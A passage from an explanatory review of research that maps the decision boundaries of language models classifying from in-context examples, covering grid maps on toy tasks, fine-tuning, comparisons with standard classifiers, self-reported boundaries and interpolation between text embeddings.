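and the boundary is where F changes sign. For the two GPT models, the researchers used the label the model wrote. The classifier here is the model together with its examples, so a different set of examples gives a different boundary.

The three tasks came from scikit-learn, a standard programming library. One has two classes that a straight line can separate, one has a small circle inside a larger one, and one has two interlocking half-moons. Each map used a grid of 50 by 50 points covering the rectangle around the examples, so it took 2,500 queries. A grid this fine can still miss small regions, as can the planes through three images.

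### Fragments where a straight line would do

With 128 examples, all the models had fragmented boundaries, with islands of one label inside the other's region, even on the task where a straight line separates the classes. Standard classifiers such as a support vector machine produced much cleaner boundaries on this kind of task. Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and didn't measure it, so their maps can't show small differences between models.

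| Change | Effect on the boundary |
|---|---|
| 8 to 256 examples (Llama 2, 7 billion parameters) | still fragmented |
| Larger models | no clear trend |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 8 (Llama 2, 7 billion) | labels flipped where the model was least certain |
| The same 32 examples in five orders (Llama 3, 8 billion) | varied with the order |
| Other label names, or "Foo" and "Bar" swapped | different regions |

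Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits, which rounds them. This shifts F slightly everywhere, but the label changes only where F was already close to zero. The researchers ran all the open models with 8-bit weights to save computation, so rounding may have added some irregularity to the other maps too.

The order of the examples in the prompt affects a language model's boundary. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest example, produces the same boundary whatever order the examples are in. Some of the irregularity in the language models' maps therefore comes from the layout of the prompt and not from the data.

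Accuracy on 100 test points tended to rise with more examples, and larger models tended to score higher. The Llama 3 and Mistral models improved about as fast as a support vector machine and a small neural network. A model can score well and still produce a fragmented map because the test points come from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid also covers corners with hardly any data.

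### Fine-tuning and extra labels

Fine-tuning a model on 1,000 artificial classification tasks made its boundary smoother, provided that the training changed the attention layers or the layer that turns tokens into vectors. Changing only the output layer helped less, and fine-tuning on the 128 examples didn't make the boundary smoother. A Llama 3 model trained only on tasks whose classes a straight line can separate also had smoother boundaries on circles, half-moons and tasks with three or four classes.

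Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to learn from examples in context. These had only 0.1 to 9.7 million parameters, but their boundaries on the half-moons were smooth. In-context learning and the transformer design therefore don't inevitably produce fragments. The fragments more likely come from training on ordinary text, or from presenting numbers as text.

*Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) still found an uneven boundary in a fine-tuned Phi-3 model, and suggested training on much more artificial data. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) trained a model on millions of artificial tasks. With 8 to 512 examples, the model was nearly as accurate as a random forest, a standard method for tables, and it kept improving up to 1,024. It also handled reordered examples well, which removes one source of irregularity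 in the boundary, although better accuracy doesn't prove that the boundary is smoother.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding the most uncertain points to the prompt. Starting with 32 examples, they mapped the grid and picked points where the two labels were closest to equally likely, keeping them well apart. They added these points with their correct labels and repeated the process until the prompt had 256 examples. The resulting boundary was smoother, and test accuracy was higher, than with the same number of randomly chosen points.

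The added points are borderline points, or as close to borderline as the grid allows. The method needs a source of correct labels for them, though. In this experiment, the labels came from a logistic regression model with a straight-line boundary, which had already learned the task perfectly from more data. Each round also requires a new map.

### Maps of newer models

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, August 2026) is the closest repetition. For each of 20 tasks in two dimensions, including spirals and checkerboards, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 60 labelled points and had it label a 20-by-20 grid. They compared the resulting maps with those of 252 versions of standard classifiers. The closest match was a Gaussian process, which predicts mainly from nearby examples and gave the same label on 91.6 per cent of the grid. The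 nearest-neighbour classifier matched on 91.0 per cent. Qwen3-235B, an open model, also behaved most like distance-based methods.

Any two classifiers that fit the same examples will agree on much of a grid, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the 91.6 per cent figure. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found a similar pattern in text classification, where three language models' answers were closer to those of a nearest-neighbour method than to those of logistic regression.

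Claude and the Gaussian process usually drew the same broad regions and disagreed mostly near the boundaries. This suggests less fragmentation than in 2024, but the methods differ in ways that would hide fragments. Garnelo and Czarnecki took a majority vote over ten runs and used a grid of 400 points instead of 2,500. They also asked for 100 labels per query, so the model could take its earlier answers into account. They shuffled the grid points between runs but not the examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order of examples still matters.

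Maps look more regular when a model answers from its training, without examples in the prompt. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested models this way in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. For instance, they asked whether a person of a certain age and education earns more than $50,000. They repeated the question for all 1,920 combinations of attributes. When they reworded it in 50 ways, Llama 3.3 70B's answers changed only in a narrow band along the boundary.

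The 2025 blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* maps many models' answers to whether points on the globe are land or water. A map with one point every two degrees takes 16,200 queries. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model answered "land" everywhere, the 7-billion-parameter version drew continents as smooth blobs, and larger models drew recognisable coastlines. The 7-billion-parameter model is about the size of several that produced fragmented boundaries in 2024. Language models can therefore draw smooth boundaries over pairs of numbers, and the fragments seem to arise when the models have to learn the rule from examples in the prompt.

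### Asking a model where its boundary is

Mapping the boundary would take many fewer queries if a model could generate its own boundary points. Mayne and colleagues tested this by prompting each model to change an input just enough to reverse its answer, then checking the results against the full map. On the income task, 97 per cent of the models' changes reversed the answer when the prompt didn't ask for a small change, but these changes often went far past the boundary. OpenAI's o3 overshot by 16 per cent of the full range of inputs on the income task and by 50 per cent on a heart disease task. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, only 36 per cent of the changes on the income task reversed the answer. Across all models and tasks, the models found a smallest possible change 15 per cent of the time.

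Claude's written rules were no more reliable. In a separate test on the 20 two-dimensional tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude for predictions and the rule behind them. Both matched the true pattern in six tasks. In four, the predictions were largely right but the rule was wrong. In the other ten, neither was right, so the model failed to learn half of the patterns even with only two features.

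### More than a few features

A grid with 50 values for each of four features needs 6.25 million queries. Mayne and colleagues kept the number down by using fewer values. Their house-price task has four features and 1,600 combinations, which is about six values per feature. With only two features, the same number of combinations would allow 40 values per feature.

A finer grid would not fix a problem with the models themselves, which can lose accuracy when the data has more columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki took their two-dimensional tasks and replaced the two columns of numbers with up to 64, each a weighted sum of the original two. The extra columns add no information and leave the pattern as simple as before. The standard classifiers did as well or better with more columns, but Claude's accuracy dropped quickly. On benchmark datasets with 16 or more columns, Claude mostly did no better than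 always guessing the most common class. It could still read wide tables, since it found and copied the answer when one of up to 60 columns contained it.

The more recent *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports more favourable results. Four models given 64 labelled rows had class-averaged F1 scores of 65.3 to 69.3, compared with 69.2 for logistic regression trained on the same rows. But one of the models scored 61.2 with no examples, so knowing what the columns mean probably helps. Garnelo and Czarnecki's tables had numbers instead of column names, so models could not use such knowledge.

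Zhao and colleagues tried to extend their maps to text with six datasets, including film reviews and news articles. They used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a plane, to turn each text into two coordinates, and put only the coordinates in the prompt. The maps were again irregular, but the model never saw the texts, so this is another test with pairs of numbers. Most grid points don't correspond to any text.

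### No halfway point between two words

Bisection works on numbers even in a prompt, because one can always add a digit to get a midpoint, such as 64.5 between 64 and 65, then 64.25 between 64 and 64.5. Words have no such midpoints. A comment on the land-and-water post illustrates this with what3words, a system that names every small square on Earth with three words. A point halfway between two coordinates on land is probably on land too, but one can't tell whether a square is land from the names of two others, because neighbouring squares have unrelated names.

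Bisection still works on the list of differences between two texts. Suppose a classifier labels "I like to run in the park" as outdoors and "I like to walk in the library" as indoors. The texts differ in two words. Replacing only the first gives "I like to walk in the park", which is presumably outdoors, so the label changes when "library" replaces "park". This search takes one step. If the texts differed in eight words, it would take three.

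The result is a pair of texts that differ by one word, and the class scores for each may be far from equal. Text has no decision boundary under the definition used for images, which requires inputs of both classes arbitrarily close together. The intermediate mixed texts may also be ungrammatical.

### Searching between embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a vector, and vectors do have midpoints. These vectors are at the start of the network, unlike the late-layer embeddings that DeepDIG's measures use. According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021), methods that blend texts mostly blend vectors of this general kind, because there is no intuitive way to combine two texts directly.

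In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) moved in small steps from the vector for "apples" to the vector for "bananas" and inserted each intermediate vector into a question about whether the fruit is red. Llama 3's answer changed smoothly from yes to no, so bisection could find a point where the two are equally likely. When the question was about the fruit's most common colour instead, the answer between apples and bananas was green. Bisection between "red" and "yellow" could therefore land on a point in a third class, as it can with images.

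These intermediate vectors don't belong to any token, so nobody could produce them by typing a prompt, whereas a blend of two photographs is still a valid image. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) reduces the problem by routing the path close to the vectors of real words.

Another solution is to turn the intermediate vectors back into text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) does this with SONAR, which represents a whole sentence as one vector and can decode vectors into sentences. Halfway between the park and library sentences above, SONAR produced "I like to walk in the park", the same sentence that replacing one word gives. It produced the first sentence a quarter of the way along and the second at three quarters. The output is readable but changes in jumps, so a borderline vector usually won't decode to a borderline sentence. *Explaining text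 classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) also interpolates between vectors and decodes the results, to collect realistic sentences on both sides of a classifier's boundary.

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) ask a model to classify a text, state a probability, and list the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. Rather than interpolate between texts, they change the weights slightly, send them back with the same text, and record the new probability. They then fit a linear formula to the results, which describes a flat surface near the original weights. Because the text never changes, this surface shows how the stated probability responds to the weights, but not which other texts are near the boundary.

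### A boundary for free text

All these methods assume a short list of labels. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, treat every possible answer as a class and define the boundary as the prompts for which the two most likely answers have equal probability. For a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, they estimate about 10^169,790 decision regions. This is an upper limit because it counts every token sequence of the maximum length, and most of these sequences are probably not the most likely answer to any prompt. Prompts are also discrete, so an exact tie would be a coincidence, and in practice one has to look for near-ties.

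Liang and colleagues look for near-ties by sampling many answers to a prompt and taking the two most likely ones. They square the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities, so a tie gives 0. With 10,000 samples, the result was within 64 of a reference value from 20,000 samples about 90 per cent of the time. That margin is wide near the boundary, because a squared difference of 64 means a difference of 8, and an error of that size could make one of two tied answers appear about 3,000 times as likely as the other.
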